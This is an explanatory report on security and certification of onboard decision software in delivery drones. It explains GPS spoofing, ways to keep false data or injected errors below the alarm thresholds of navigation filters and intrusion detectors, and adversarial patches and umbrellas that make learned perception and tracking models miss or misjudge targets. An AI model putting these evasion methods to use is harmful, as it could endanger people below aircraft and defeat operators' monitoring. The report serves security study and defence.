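# Security of onboard decision software in unmanned aircraft, and how it is certified

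## How an unmanned aircraft makes decisions on board

An unmanned aircraft, or drone, flies with no pilot on board. Together with its ground equipment and the radio links between the two, it forms an unmanned aircraft system. In the basic arrangement described in *Overview of Security of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (Vanderveen, 2023), onboard sensors send data to a flight controller, which controls the propulsion and reports by radio to an operator at a ground control station, who sends commands back. In earlier generations of common drones, the operator made most of the important decisions. Manufacturers have since moved many of these decisions into onboard software, including where to fly, what to avoid and when to land.

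The amount of decision-making done on board varies a good deal. *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems* (Sheh, Geappen and Harriss) reserves the word "automation" for systems that execute predefined instructions and can deviate from them only in simple ways, such as stopping at an obstacle. It uses "autonomy" for systems that make decisions independently, from their own sensing and computation. A single aircraft can have both. Even a drone that a person steers by hand may correct for wind on its own, so a pilot who commands slow flight into a strong headwind may not realise that the aircraft is already close to its mechanical limits.

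Parcel delivery now brings such software into contact with large numbers of people. Greenawalt (2026), in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, reports 11 US sites in August 2026 and hundreds of thousands of packages delivered so far that year. Zipline (2026), which began with medical supplies, claims more than 20 million items delivered and 135 million autonomous miles flown. These are the companies' own figures, but even if the true numbers are much lower, the technology is already in use.

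### A delivery drone that has to land

The running example is a delivery drone that cannot finish its flight. It selects a landing spot, checks the spot for people and descends, all without commands from a pilot.

Amazon describes one such procedure, called Safe Contingent Landing. Sudden wind, a cell tower outage, unexpected emergency air traffic or several failures in redundant systems can trigger it. The drone changes from forward to vertical flight along its planned route and descends slowly while cameras and radar scan the ground for people, animals, buildings, poles, vehicles and unsuitable terrain. If something blocks the landing spot, the software looks for another nearby. Amazon's staff monitor the flight, but the onboard navigation system can make the landing decision itself.

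Such landings are exceptions. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the company's MK30 drone normally drops its package from about 13 feet and touches the ground only at its base. Wing, a competitor, keeps its aircraft at around 23 feet and lowers the box on a tether, according to Yanko Design's *Wing’s Walmart drones are coming to Denver and Seattle* (2026). An ordinary drop still requires a similar judgement. AVweb's *Amazon to Expand Drone Delivery to Nearly 500 U.S. Cities* (2026) reports that the MK30's onboard system determines whether the drop area is clear before releasing the package.

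Amazon describes what its system does but not its internal design. The example therefore takes its behaviour from Amazon's description and its internal layout from PX4, an open-source autopilot whose developers publish its architecture in detail, including update rates. An aircraft that behaves as Amazon describes may not share PX4's layout.

### One decision cycle

The cycle starts with sensors. Gyroscopes and accelerometers in an inertial measurement unit measure rotation and acceleration. Most PX4 drivers sample the unit 1,000 times a second and publish the integrated result 250 times a second. A satellite receiver, a barometer and a magnetometer add position, height and heading at lower rates.

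An estimator then combines these readings into a state estimate, which is the aircraft's computed position, velocity and attitude. PX4 uses an extended Kalman filter, a method that alternates between predicting and correcting. The filter predicts the new state from the inertial data. When another sensor reports, it corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − expected measurement)

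The gain K reflects how much weight the filter gives the measurement relative to the prediction. With a predicted height of 30 metres, a barometer reading of 31 metres and a gain of 0.2, the new estimate is 30.2 metres. By default, PX4's filter starts using satellite data only after several conditions have held for ten seconds without a break, including that the receiver tracks at least six satellites and reports a horizontal error below 3 metres.

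The filter estimates the aircraft's position, velocity and attitude, along with sensor biases, the local magnetic field, the wind and the height of the terrain. It estimates nothing about people, parked cars or washing lines, so an aircraft can have an excellent state estimate and no information about who is standing underneath it.

That information comes from perception, the software that turns camera and radar data into a description of the surroundings. Amazon says in *A drone program taking flight* that it detects static objects such as chimneys with multi-view stereo vision, which computes distance by comparing images from different viewpoints, and moving objects such as paragliders or helicopters with machine learning. Near the ground, stereo vision also determines whether a small area around the delivery point is clear. Amazon says that trained models in its British service recognise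 people, animals, physical barriers and other aircraft. Such a model typically outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a label and a confidence score, and a threshold on that score determines whether the rest of the system treats the object as present.

The planner uses the state estimate and the perceived scene to choose an action. The landing drone's planner compares candidate patches of ground, rejects those with something on them and computes a path to the best remaining one. Planning takes computing time, which limits how fast the aircraft can fly. PX4's *Obstacle Avoidance* describes an older version of PX4 in which a local planner issued about 30 messages a second and allowed flight at roughly 3 metres per second, while a global planner issued about 10 a second and allowed 1 to 1.5 metres per second.

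The planner outputs a setpoint, a target value for position or velocity. The autopilot's position controller compares the setpoint with the estimated position and computes the tilt and thrust needed to eliminate the difference. A mixer converts these into a command for each motor, based on the motors' positions on the airframe. The sensors measure the resulting movement, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the drone is hovering at 30 metres and the planner has picked a lawn six metres to the east to land on. A child then walks onto the lawn. If perception detects the child, it adds a person to the scene, the planner discards the lawn, and the next setpoint leads to an empty driveway. If perception misses the child, the drone comes down on the child even though the position estimate is accurate, the controller tracks its setpoint to within centimetres, and the motors respond correctly.

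### Which computer does what

A simple drone needs only a flight controller, the small board that runs the autopilot. Aircraft with cameras and planners usually carry a second machine, which PX4's *Companion Computers* calls a companion or mission computer. The usual division of labour looks like this:

| Computer | What it usually runs | Part in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot board | Sensor drivers, state estimator, controllers, mixer and emergency rules, on a small real-time operating system | Keeps the drone stable and flies the descent |
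| Mission computer | Computer vision, planning and other heavy software, mostly on Linux | Finds the landing spot and checks it for people |
| Ground control station | Mission planning, configuration and monitoring | Loads the route and limits before take-off, shows the landing to the operator |

The work of the mission computer and the autopilot overlaps. PX4's *Computer Vision* lists functions that run mainly on the mission computer but supply the autopilot's state estimate. One is visual-inertial odometry, which works out the aircraft's motion from camera images and inertial data when satellite positions are missing or unreliable. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, describe operators using the ground station to set speeds, altitudes and waypoints, so onboard decisions also depend partly on data prepared on the ground.

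Mission data can reach the onboard computer through the autopilot. In MathWorks' *Onboard Computer Path Planning Interface for PX4 SITL Deployable on NVIDIA Jetson*, a worked example with a simulated autopilot, the operator uploads a mission from the ground station, the autopilot forwards the waypoints to the onboard computer, and the planner there helps set the path. According to PX4, however, communication with the ground and the cloud usually passes through the onboard computer, or mission computer. The computer with the largest and most general software is therefore often the one exposed to outside traffic.

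PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* describes a mode in which the autopilot follows setpoints for position, velocity, attitude or thrust from an outside source, such as the mission computer. The autopilot must receive a signal at least twice a second that the source is still running, and it takes back control if the signal stops. This check doesn't test whether the setpoints are sensible, so a planner that steadily sends the drone toward an occupied lawn would pass it.

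### Rules, planners and learned models

"Decision software" covers programs that work in very different ways, and the differences affect how anyone could test them or tamper with them.

The oldest kind of decision software follows fixed rules, each pairing a condition with an action chosen by an engineer. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* sets out rules for a low battery, a lost radio link, a lost position and a breach of the geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area. The actions range from a warning, through hovering, returning and landing, to shutting everything down. If several rules trigger at once, the software takes the most severe action. Some rules require a calculation, such as one that sends the aircraft home when its remaining battery time falls to the time needed to return plus a margin. Fixed rules are easy to inspect but crude. The basic geofence rule acts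 only after the aircraft has crossed the boundary, and the basic landing action brings it down at its current position, regardless of what is below.

An optimising planner scores many possible actions and takes the best. Sheh and colleagues mention power consumption and the riskiness of a path as typical criteria. For the delivery drone the score might be

cost = a × energy + b × distance to the nearest person + c × slope of the ground

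with b negative, so that distance from people lowers the cost. An engineer can read the weights and work out why the driveway beat the lawn. The answer is only as good as the scene that the planner received, however, and a missing person contributes nothing to the sum.

Learned perception replaces written rules with a model trained on a large set of example images. Nobody can write rules for every way a person might look from above, such as in a raincoat or under a parasol, so machine learning entered commercial service first in perception, and Amazon describes using it there.

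A learned control policy produces the motion commands themselves. Sheh and colleagues compare two versions of a robot that catches a ball. One calculates the ball's flight from equations of physics, and the other learns from many throws where to move. The learned version accounts for air resistance and wind without anyone modelling them. If the robot is moved to the Moon, an engineer can change the gravity term in the equations. The learned version has no such term to change, and after retraining nobody can tell whether some of its behaviour still depends on Earth's gravity.

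Finally, some models take instructions in ordinary language. Given "land behind the house, away from the dog", such a model would produce waypoints or a request to an existing planner. Speech control is not new. Vanderveen reproduces a list of trends from a 2020 survey by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, and the list already includes speech-directed flight. A fixed set of commands is much easier to test than free sentences, because a tester can try every command.

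Rules, planners and learned perception are in service today. Treating learned control policies and language-driven planning as experimental in civil aircraft seems prudent, because the delivery companies' descriptions offer no comparable evidence that either is used to fly parcels. Results also lag in military use, despite strong reasons to hurry. According to Defense Daily, Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thinks that technology for drones with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise.

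### Safety and security

Safety deals with harm from faults, such as a failed motor, a programming error or a model that mistakes a sleeping dog for a shrub. Security deals with harm from an adversary, who either wants the harm or accepts it while pursuing something else. Vanderveen defines a threat as consisting of an asset, an agent and an adverse action by that agent on the asset. For the delivery drone, the asset could be the people in the garden, the agent a person with a grudge, and the action a change to the software that checks for people.

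An accidental failure and an attack may cause the same injury, but guarding against them takes different engineering. Safety engineers reason from how often failures occur. If two independent units each fail once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. That calculation doesn't hold for an attack, because an attacker can choose when to strike and, if both units run the same program, can defeat them together with one well-chosen input.

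PX4's estimator can use redundant sensors to handle sensor faults. With two inertial units and two magnetometers, it can run four copies of the filter, each on a different pair of sensors, and select the copy whose data are most consistent. This helps when a sensor sticks or drifts, but not when the planner is corrupted, because all four copies can agree on the correct position while the aircraft flies to the wrong destination.

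Amazon says that its engineers switch off motors or sensors in mid-flight and test how the drone responds to fog, blocked landing zones and unfamiliar objects. These tests provide useful evidence about conditions that arise by accident, but an attacker looks for conditions that the tests left out.

After a crash, it may not be obvious whether an attacker caused it. Yanko Design reports that a Wing drone crashed and caught fire in Kemah, Texas, in March 2026, with a power line as the suspected cause. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that US authorities are investigating the crash of an Amazon drone in Michigan. Nothing in either report points to an attacker. Ruling out an attack generally requires records of the software's inputs and decisions, because a damaged airframe looks much the same whether or not there was an attack.

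### Airworthiness, certification and software integrity

An aircraft is airworthy if it meets its approved design and is safe to operate. A well-built drone that departs from its approved design is not airworthy, nor is one that matches the design but has a cracked rotor.

In certification, an aviation authority establishes that a design meets the applicable requirements. The applicant supplies evidence, such as analyses, test results and records of how it developed the software, and the authority examines it and issues a certificate if satisfied. Permission to operate is separate and covers who may fly the aircraft, where and under what conditions. Amazon is referring to permission to operate when it says that the British regulator has approved the MK30 to conduct operations. Whether a drone needs a certified design depends on the risk of the operation, and many fly legally without one.

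Software integrity is the assurance that the code, models and data on the aircraft are exactly those that were approved. On the delivery drone, this covers the autopilot, the planner, the numerical weights of the perception model, the geofence and the route. Suppose the approved software treats an object as a person when the model's confidence exceeds 0.3, and someone raises that threshold to 0.9. The drone would still pass every check of its motors and sensors, but it would land in places it previously would have rejected. This one change makes the drone unairworthy, because it no longer meets its approved design.

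Integrity requires the installed software to match the approved version, even as operators regularly update their aircraft. Amazon says that each software update goes through the same tests before the drones may carry deliveries again. Software that matches the approved version can still be unsafe, because the approved perception model may fail to detect a person under some combination of light, clothing or pattern that no test contained. Anyone who finds that combination can make the drone descend onto an occupied spot without changing its software.

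## How attacks on decisions differ from attacks on navigation

A delivery drone that lands in the wrong garden may have a false position, or it may have the right position and a false address. The parcel ends up in the same place either way, but the attacker needs different tools in each case and the operator needs different evidence to work out what happened. Writing the drone's decision as a function shows where the two attacks diverge:

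u = π(x̂, z, m; θ)

The decision code π chooses an action u, such as "descend here", based on the state estimate x̂, the perceived scene z, and the mission data m, which includes the route, the delivery address and the geofence. It also uses the learned parameters θ, which are the numerical weights of any trained model.

An attack on navigation corrupts x̂, while an attack on decisions corrupts z, m, θ or π. An attacker might hide a person from the cameras (z), move the delivery address by one street (m), alter the weights of the model that recognises people (θ), or delete the line of code that compares a path with the geofence (π). In the landing drone, θ helps to produce z, but the formula lists them separately because an attacker can falsify the scene from the lawn, whereas changing the weights requires access to the training process or to the aircraft's files.

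### Jamming and spoofing satellite signals

A satellite receiver computes its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are faint when they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter nearby can drown them out (jamming), leaving the receiver without a position. In spoofing, the transmitter broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals, and the receiver keeps reporting a position, but a false one. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) that civilian GPS signals are unencrypted. A receiver will therefore accept a counterfeit that is slightly stronger than the real signal. An autopilot can respond to jamming by applying its rule for a lost position, but spoofed data look normal and so may not trigger that rule.

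*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a spoofer built at the University of Texas that takes over a receiver without an obvious break in the signal. The spoofer tracks the real signals, works out its own position, and generates copies that match the real signals to within a few metres at the target's antenna. The copies are initially too weak to have any effect, and the spoofer raises their power until they are slightly stronger than the originals. The receiver's tracking loops, which keep it locked to each signal, then follow the copies, and the spoofer gradually shifts the copies' timing. The team considers a receiver completely captured once each copy has shifted by 2 microseconds, equivalent to about 600 metres, or is ten times as powerful as the original.

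On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, the team tried this at White Sands Missile Range on a Hornet Mini, a drone about five feet long and about ten pounds, configured as its manufacturer sold it. Its navigation filter combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors. The spoofer was on a hilltop about 620 metres away while the drone hovered automatically at 60 feet, with a safety pilot ready to take over.

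Once the spoofer had captured the receiver, it added a false velocity. The drone's estimated position drifted away from the commanded hover point, and the flight controller compensated by flying the drone in the opposite direction. Vertical control was less direct because the filter took height from the altimeter instead of GPS, but it still used GPS vertical velocity to predict the next height. A false climb therefore made the controller lower the drone, which dropped sharply in the last three demonstrations. The researchers claim short-term control in three dimensions, based on these tests and others at the university.

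That falls well short of stealing a drone and flying it to a chosen address. The spoofer's operator had to know the drone's true position to within metres, in real time, and the researchers concede that causing a crash is much easier than fine control. The Daily Texan's *UT research team developed software to hack into GPS-enabled devices* (2012) reports that about $2,000 of a budget of roughly $100,000 went on off-the-shelf parts for the spoofer. Expertise was harder to find than parts, although Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build a sophisticated spoofer from scratch in a year. They also thought a low-cost commercial signal simulator would be enough to disrupt a commercial drone's navigation.

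The evidence for the most famous alleged case of drone spoofing is much weaker. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone, but how it did so is disputed. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's communications, which left it flying home on GPS alone, and had then spoofed its position so that it landed in Iran. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because the aircraft should have been using encrypted military signals. They also mention a conjecture that, if the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian GPS, jamming the military signals and spoofing the civilian ones might have worked. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* likewise treats the capture as a reason for concern but not as proof. Later surveys, including the one by Shrestha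 and colleagues and Wang, Li and colleagues' *A survey on cybersecurity attacks and defenses for unmanned aerial systems* (2023), nevertheless present spoofing as the established cause.

### The innovation test

Navigation filters have a standard check against bad measurements. It uses the innovation, ν, which is the measurement minus the value that the filter expected. Before using the measurement, the filter compares ν with S, the variance it expects ν to have given the sensor's noise and the uncertainty of the prediction. It accepts the measurement if

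ν²/S ≤ threshold

Suppose the expected standard deviation is 2 metres, so S is 4 square metres. If errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of genuine measurements give a result below 3.84. A sudden jump of 20 metres gives 400/4 = 100, and the filter rejects it. A discrepancy of 0.5 metres gives 0.25/4, or about 0.06, and passes. Any discrepancy up to about 3.9 metres passes.

Choosing the threshold involves a compromise, since a 95% threshold also rejects one valid measurement in twenty. PX4 lets engineers set the limit for each type of measurement as a number of standard deviations. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, logs a test ratio for each sensor, according to its documentation page *EKF2 Estimation System*. It rejects measurements with a ratio above 1, while good sensors typically stay below 0.3 in flight.

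A spoofer can avoid the 20-metre jump by moving the false position gradually. Against a simplified filter that corrects only position, with a gain of 0.2 and five satellite measurements a second, the attacker could move it by 0.1 metres per measurement. The filter's estimate falls behind the false position until the gap reaches 0.5 metres. Each correction is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 metres, so the gap stops growing. The test result settles at 0.06, well below the threshold, while the position error grows by 30 metres a minute. A real filter also checks velocity against its inertial sensors, which restricts the attacker, but it still has to tolerate some disagreement because those sensors drift.

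An attacker can get even a large, sudden jump in position accepted by transmitting the false signal for long enough. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes a filter that at first rejects a jump in satellite position but resets to the satellite data if the discrepancy continues, usually after about seven seconds. The reset is reasonable protection against accidental faults, because the inertial prediction might be the one in error.

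PX4 lets users choose between two modes for handling satellite data. The default mode treats the data as generally reliable and may reset to them when no other source of horizontal position is available. The dead-reckoning mode avoids such resets while the aircraft still has another source of position or velocity, such as an airspeed sensor or a camera that measures movement over the ground. Neither mode can automatically detect false satellite data at startup, because the filter has no earlier position to compare them with.

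### Why a hidden person leaves the test silent

Suppose the drone is again hovering 30 metres above a lawn with a child on it, but someone has removed the child from z, for instance with an adversarial image, a pattern designed to make the perception model fail. The next satellite measurement is 0.5 metres from the prediction, so the innovation test again gives 0.06 and the measurement passes. The result would have been the same if the model had detected the child, because z does not appear in ν²/S.

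To catch the error, the aircraft needs another source of information about the ground, such as radar, and a rule for what to do when the sources conflict. A stricter threshold would only make the filter discard more genuine position measurements. Even the best available protection against spoofing wouldn't help, because a receiver that could verify the origin of every satellite signal would still provide no information about the child.

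The test also does not detect corrupted mission data, because a drone flying to a false address still gets measurements that agree with its predictions.

### Staying below an alarm threshold

The innovation test judges measurements one at a time. Some researchers have proposed detectors that monitor the vehicle's behaviour over a longer period, so that small errors add up. Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2020), in *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques*, tested whether an attacker could get past two of these. One detector uses control invariants, a mathematical model of how the vehicle normally responds to its inputs, and the other uses an extended Kalman filter. Both add up the difference between predicted and actual behaviour over a window of a few seconds and raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold:

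alarm if Σ |predicted − actual| > τ

The researchers tested three real vehicles (two small drones and a ground rover) and five simulated ones. They recorded each vehicle's inputs and outputs, fitted a model to the data, and used the model to estimate the detectors' thresholds. Five to seven missions provided enough data for an accurate model.

In one attack, the researchers added small false values to GPS and gyroscope readings and stopped whenever the accumulated error approached the detector's threshold. The detector resets its total for each window, so they could then start again. The vehicles ended up roughly 8 to 15 metres off course on missions of 35 to 50 metres. In simulation, a drone on a 5-kilometre mission strayed by up to 160 metres. Another attack intermittently delayed sensor readings by keeping the processor busy, which lengthened missions by 30% to 68%.

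In the most damaging attack, the attacker waited until the drone changed flight mode, for example from cruising to landing. The detectors predict behaviour poorly at these moments, so they need looser thresholds to avoid false alarms, which lets the attacker inject larger errors. A real drone weighing 150 grams crashed in four of five missions, one weighing nearly 2 kilograms crashed in four of ten, and the simulated drones crashed in 24 of 30.

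These results are better evidence that the detectors are weak than that the attack is easy. The researchers replaced software libraries on the vehicles with malicious versions rather than interfering with the sensors from outside. An attacker would already need to be able to inject code, but would not need full control of the operating system or the ability to alter firmware. The researchers note that sound waves aimed at the sensors could produce similar errors but would be harder to use in practice. They also worked out their own plausible thresholds for the detectors, so it is unknown how a carefully tuned commercial detector would have performed. When they applied a tighter threshold published for a different rover, the deviation on a simulated 50-metre mission fell to 4 metres.

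Dash and colleagues suggest monitoring windows of varying length and thresholds that change with the flight mode, but they leave designing these defences to future work. Even a detector without these weaknesses would detect only unusual movement, so it would not flag a drone that descends smoothly onto an occupied lawn, since the drone moves just as it would over an empty one.

### Comparing the two kinds of attack

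Surveys usually classify attacks by the part of the system the attacker enters or disrupts. Wang and colleagues divide them into attacks on communication, software, payload and machine learning, and put GPS spoofing under payload because they count sensors as payload. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025) places GPS spoofing among attacks on the aircraft's functionality, together with denial of service and the exploitation of recorded video.

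Such categories help engineers find weak points, but they don't show which check would detect an attack. Shrestha and colleagues note that injected code can alter sensor readings or control algorithms. An innovation test may catch altered position readings, which corrupt x̂, but it can't detect altered decision code, which corrupts π. The table therefore compares attacks by what they corrupt. Attacks on decisions have two columns because a printed pattern on a lawn and an altered file call for very different responses.

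| | Navigation attack by radio (x̂) | Attack on the perceived scene (z) | Attack on mission data, model or code (m, θ, π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A transmitter within radio range, about 620 metres away at White Sands | An object, pattern or light in view of the sensors | A way into the ground station, training process, update system or aircraft |
| Persistence | Usually ends when the transmission stops or the aircraft leaves the area | Lasts while the object is in view | Lasts until someone replaces the altered file |
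| Spread across a fleet | Aircraft within range | Aircraft with a similar model that encounter the same trick | Every aircraft that loads the same file |
| Visible signs | Large innovations, odd signal strength or disagreement between sensors, but few signs if the attacker is careful | Nothing unusual in the navigation data; saved images may show the missed object | Nothing unusual in the navigation data; files may differ from the approved copies |
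| Useful defences | Authenticated signals, special antennas, other navigation sensors | A different type of sensor, tests with manipulated inputs | Access control, signed files, checks on training data |
| Recovery | Use another source of position or leave the area | Climb away and choose another spot | Ground the affected aircraft, restore trusted files and find the point of entry |

For an operator with hundreds of drones, the most important difference is how far an attack can spread. A spoofer threatens nearby aircraft. There may be many of them around a busy depot, but the operator can reroute later flights. An altered file can reach aircraft in different cities on the same morning. Shrestha and colleagues point out that operators often keep flight paths and no-fly zones in databases, and that an attacker who can change those records could alter routes or disable the zones. A poisoned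 perception model could spread in the same way and would be harder to detect, because the file on every aircraft might match the approved version.

Defences against spoofing have weaknesses. Shepard and colleagues explain that monitoring for unusual signal power typically misses counterfeit signals only slightly stronger than the real ones. Checks for distortion in the received signal can mistake reflections from buildings for spoofing, and most antenna-based methods require extra hardware. *Drone Hack* recommends that civil drones above 18 pounds on non-recreational flights be required to pass four standard spoofing scenarios, either by remaining unaffected or by detecting the attack. This requirement would not have covered the Hornet Mini that the team had brought down, which weighed about 10 pounds.

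Another approach is to give the aircraft independent ways of finding its position. ASSURE's *Mitigating GPS and ADS-B Risks for UAS* (2023), a study for the FAA, examined navigation by optical flow, which measures movement from successive camera images, and by variations in the Earth's magnetic field. Much of its test data came from simulated flights. Either method could reduce an aircraft's dependence on satellites, but optical flow adds navigation to the camera's other uses, which complicates the distinction between attacks on navigation and attacks on decisions.

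### Cases that involve both

PX4 can use optical flow and positions from an external vision system in its navigation filter, so a camera used for localisation may contribute to both x̂ and z. If someone projected a moving pattern onto the lawn, the movement could shift the drone's estimate of its own velocity, and the pattern could also hide a person from the perception model. The innovation test might catch the false velocity by comparing it with the other sensors, but it would not catch the missing person. The projection would be both a navigation attack and an attack on decisions, and the aircraft needs a defence against each.

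False positions can also distort the scene. A planner that has a power line stored on its map may steer the aircraft into it if the aircraft's position is wrong by ten metres, even though the perception model made no mistake. One way to classify such cases is by the quantity that would have to be correct for the aircraft to choose the right action. Here that quantity is x̂, so the attack is on navigation even though the harm comes through the planner.

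The same question applies to a geofence. If a spoofer makes a drone's position appear to be outside the permitted area, the geofence rule may make it land. The rule works as intended, and correcting x̂ would let the flight continue, so this is a navigation attack. If an attacker has instead moved the boundary in the mission data, the position is correct and the error is in m. The logs of both flights may show the same geofence breach and then a landing. To tell them apart, an investigator has to compare the recorded position with an independent track, such as one from radar, and the boundary with the approved version.

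Sometimes the alarm itself causes the unwanted decision. ArduPilot monitors how far its compass, position and velocity data disagree with its predictions. If two of the three exceed a limit for one second during autonomous flight, the default response is to land. ArduPilot publishes a log from a real flight in which interference, probably from a powerful radio tower, made the GPS report inaccurate positions and velocities. The software detected the problem and switched the vehicle to landing mode. This wasn't an attack, but an attacker who only wanted to force a drone down could aim for the same result and wouldn't need to hide the interference. Dash and colleagues found that the larger errors they introduced sometimes triggered a fail-safe landing. They suggest that an attacker could use such a landing to bring a drone down at a convenient place, but they didn't demonstrate this. The delivery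 drone's safety would then depend on perception rather than navigation, because it would have to detect people at an unplanned landing spot.

Neither definition covers an attack on the motor commands. One version of the mode-change attack in the same study overwrites these commands when the drone starts to land. The aircraft may know where it is, perceive the scene correctly and choose the right action, so that every input to the formula and u itself are correct, but the motors receive a different command. This attack needs much the same access as one on the decision code, so the place to look for it is the software installed on the aircraft.

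## Deceiving the aircraft's perception

A patterned sheet on a car roof, a beam of light, a false radio message or a written sign can corrupt z, the perceived scene, without changing the aircraft's files. When the target is a trained model, this is an evasion attack, in which the attacker manipulates the model's input but not its weights.

### How an evasion attack works

The standard definition starts with an input x, such as a camera image, whose correct answer is y. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

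maximise L(f(x + δ; θ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, θ its weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from y. The bound ε keeps the change small. Under the most common measure of size, no pixel value may change by more than ε. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used a bound of 16/255, or about 6% of a pixel's full range.

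Such small changes matter because their effects add up. Suppose a model's score for "person" is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, where each weight is either 0.0005 or −0.0005. If the attacker shifts each pixel by 0.06 in whichever direction lowers the score, the total drops by 10,000 × 0.0005 × 0.06 = 0.3. A person who scored 0.5 now scores 0.2, and a landing drone with a detection threshold of 0.3 treats the lawn as empty. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out. Real models are more complicated, but many behave enough like weighted sums over small changes for the same arithmetic to apply.

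An attacker usually needs the model's weights to find the best directions in which to change the input (a white-box attack). Without them (a black-box attack), the attacker can query the model repeatedly, or design the change on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Chang and colleagues' optimised noise imposed the attacker's goal on the vision-language model they designed it for in up to 94% of cases, but in at most 14% on a second model and about 1% on a third.

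Someone standing on the ground can't edit the drone's camera image, but can change the surface of an object in it. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, a study of misleading signs, write the altered image as

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ a

where a is the printed pattern, the mask m is 1 on the pixels it covers and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The bound now applies to the area of the change instead of its strength. The pattern can be any colour, but it has to stay on the object.

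The attacker doesn't know which image the camera will take. An object of width s at distance d covers F × s/d pixels, where F is the camera's focal length in pixels. If F is 1,000, a sheet 1.2 metres wide covers 30 pixels from 40 metres away and 20 pixels from 60 metres, so fine detail disappears as the drone climbs. A slanted view squashes the pattern, bright sun washes it out, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. Researchers therefore choose a pattern that maximises the average loss over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, which makes it weaker in any single view but more dependable across views. In Burbano and colleagues' tests, signs tailored to a single image succeeded in 84% of cases on those images and 48% on new ones, while a sign optimised for many images at once achieved 73% and 71% respectively.

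### Vehicles and people seen from above

A missed detection can make the drone land on a person, as in the example of the child on the lawn. Detecting a person who isn't there makes the drone reject a safe spot and use up its battery looking for another.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested whether printed patterns could make YOLOv3, a widely used detector, miss cars. They had retrained the detector on overhead images and knew its weights. They printed a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the car's roof, and strips 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide to lay around the car. They then filmed three cars from a height of about 40 metres (5,225 frames) and from a drone at about 60 metres (2,126 frames).

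When the researchers inserted the patterns into images by computer, the strips worked better, cutting the detector's confidence by 86% on average, against 73% for the roof sheet. Outdoors, the roof sheet worked better in the footage from 40 metres, cutting confidence by 66% to 80%, while the strips cut it by only 57% or 25%. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof sheet being more consistently visible. In the drone footage, the roof sheet's effect varied widely, and the results included cuts of 79% in shade and 25% in sunlight.

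If a car normally scores 0.9, a reduction to 21% of that score gives about 0.19, and a detection threshold of 0.3 would exclude the car. A reduction to 75% gives 0.68, so the car would still be detected. The percentages are averages over many frames, and no aircraft acted on the detections, so the experiment shows that the detector lost confidence, not that an aircraft made a wrong manoeuvre. Part of the effect comes simply from covering the roof. In the computer-edited images, a random pattern there cut the detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, from 56% to 20%, and the optimised pattern cut it to 6%. The results don't apply directly to people, who have less room for a large print, although a blanket or an umbrella could carry one.

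### Drones that follow a target

Many camera drones can follow a person automatically. The user selects the person in one image, and a tracking model draws a box around the same person in each new frame. Most of these drones estimate distance from the size of the box. A shrinking box normally means the person is moving away, so the drone flies closer until the box regains its original size.

An attacker can exploit this by making the tracker draw a box that is too small. The height of the box is F × s/d for a person of height s at distance d. If a pattern halves that height, the controller restores it by halving d, so a drone that started 12 metres away ends up at 6. If the box keeps shrinking as the pattern fills more of the image, the drone keeps moving closer.

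Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, printed such patterns on umbrellas. The person whom the drone is following opens the umbrella, points it at the drone and hides behind it. The team flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing what tracking models they used:

| Drone | Starting distance | Pulled within 9 m | Pulled within 6 m | Crashed (within 0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
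| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 8 of 10 |

A net gun has a range of nine metres, and the team caught a Mini 4 Pro with one. The two drones that crashed are very light and started close to the person. The researchers suspect that these models lack a check on the tracker's output that DJI's more advanced drone has. Only one of their umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern happened to resemble a standing person.

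The paper's claim of a 100% success rate comes from a different experiment, with a drone the team had built around tracking models it knew. An operator carried this drone forward by hand, from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, until the box returned to its original size. Some of those starting points were already within the 9 metres that counted as a capture, so the crash results are more informative. Patterns designed for a gradual approach brought the drone within half a metre every time, against both tracking models the team tested them on. This is good evidence that the box keeps shrinking at close range, but carrying the drone leaves out flight dynamics and any emergency braking.

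The same umbrella could protect someone from a stalker's drone, as Xie and colleagues point out, but using it against a police drone following a suspect would be an attack.

### Obstacles at the wrong distance

Stereo vision calculates distance from disparity, the shift in an object's position between the images from two cameras:

distance = F × B / disparity

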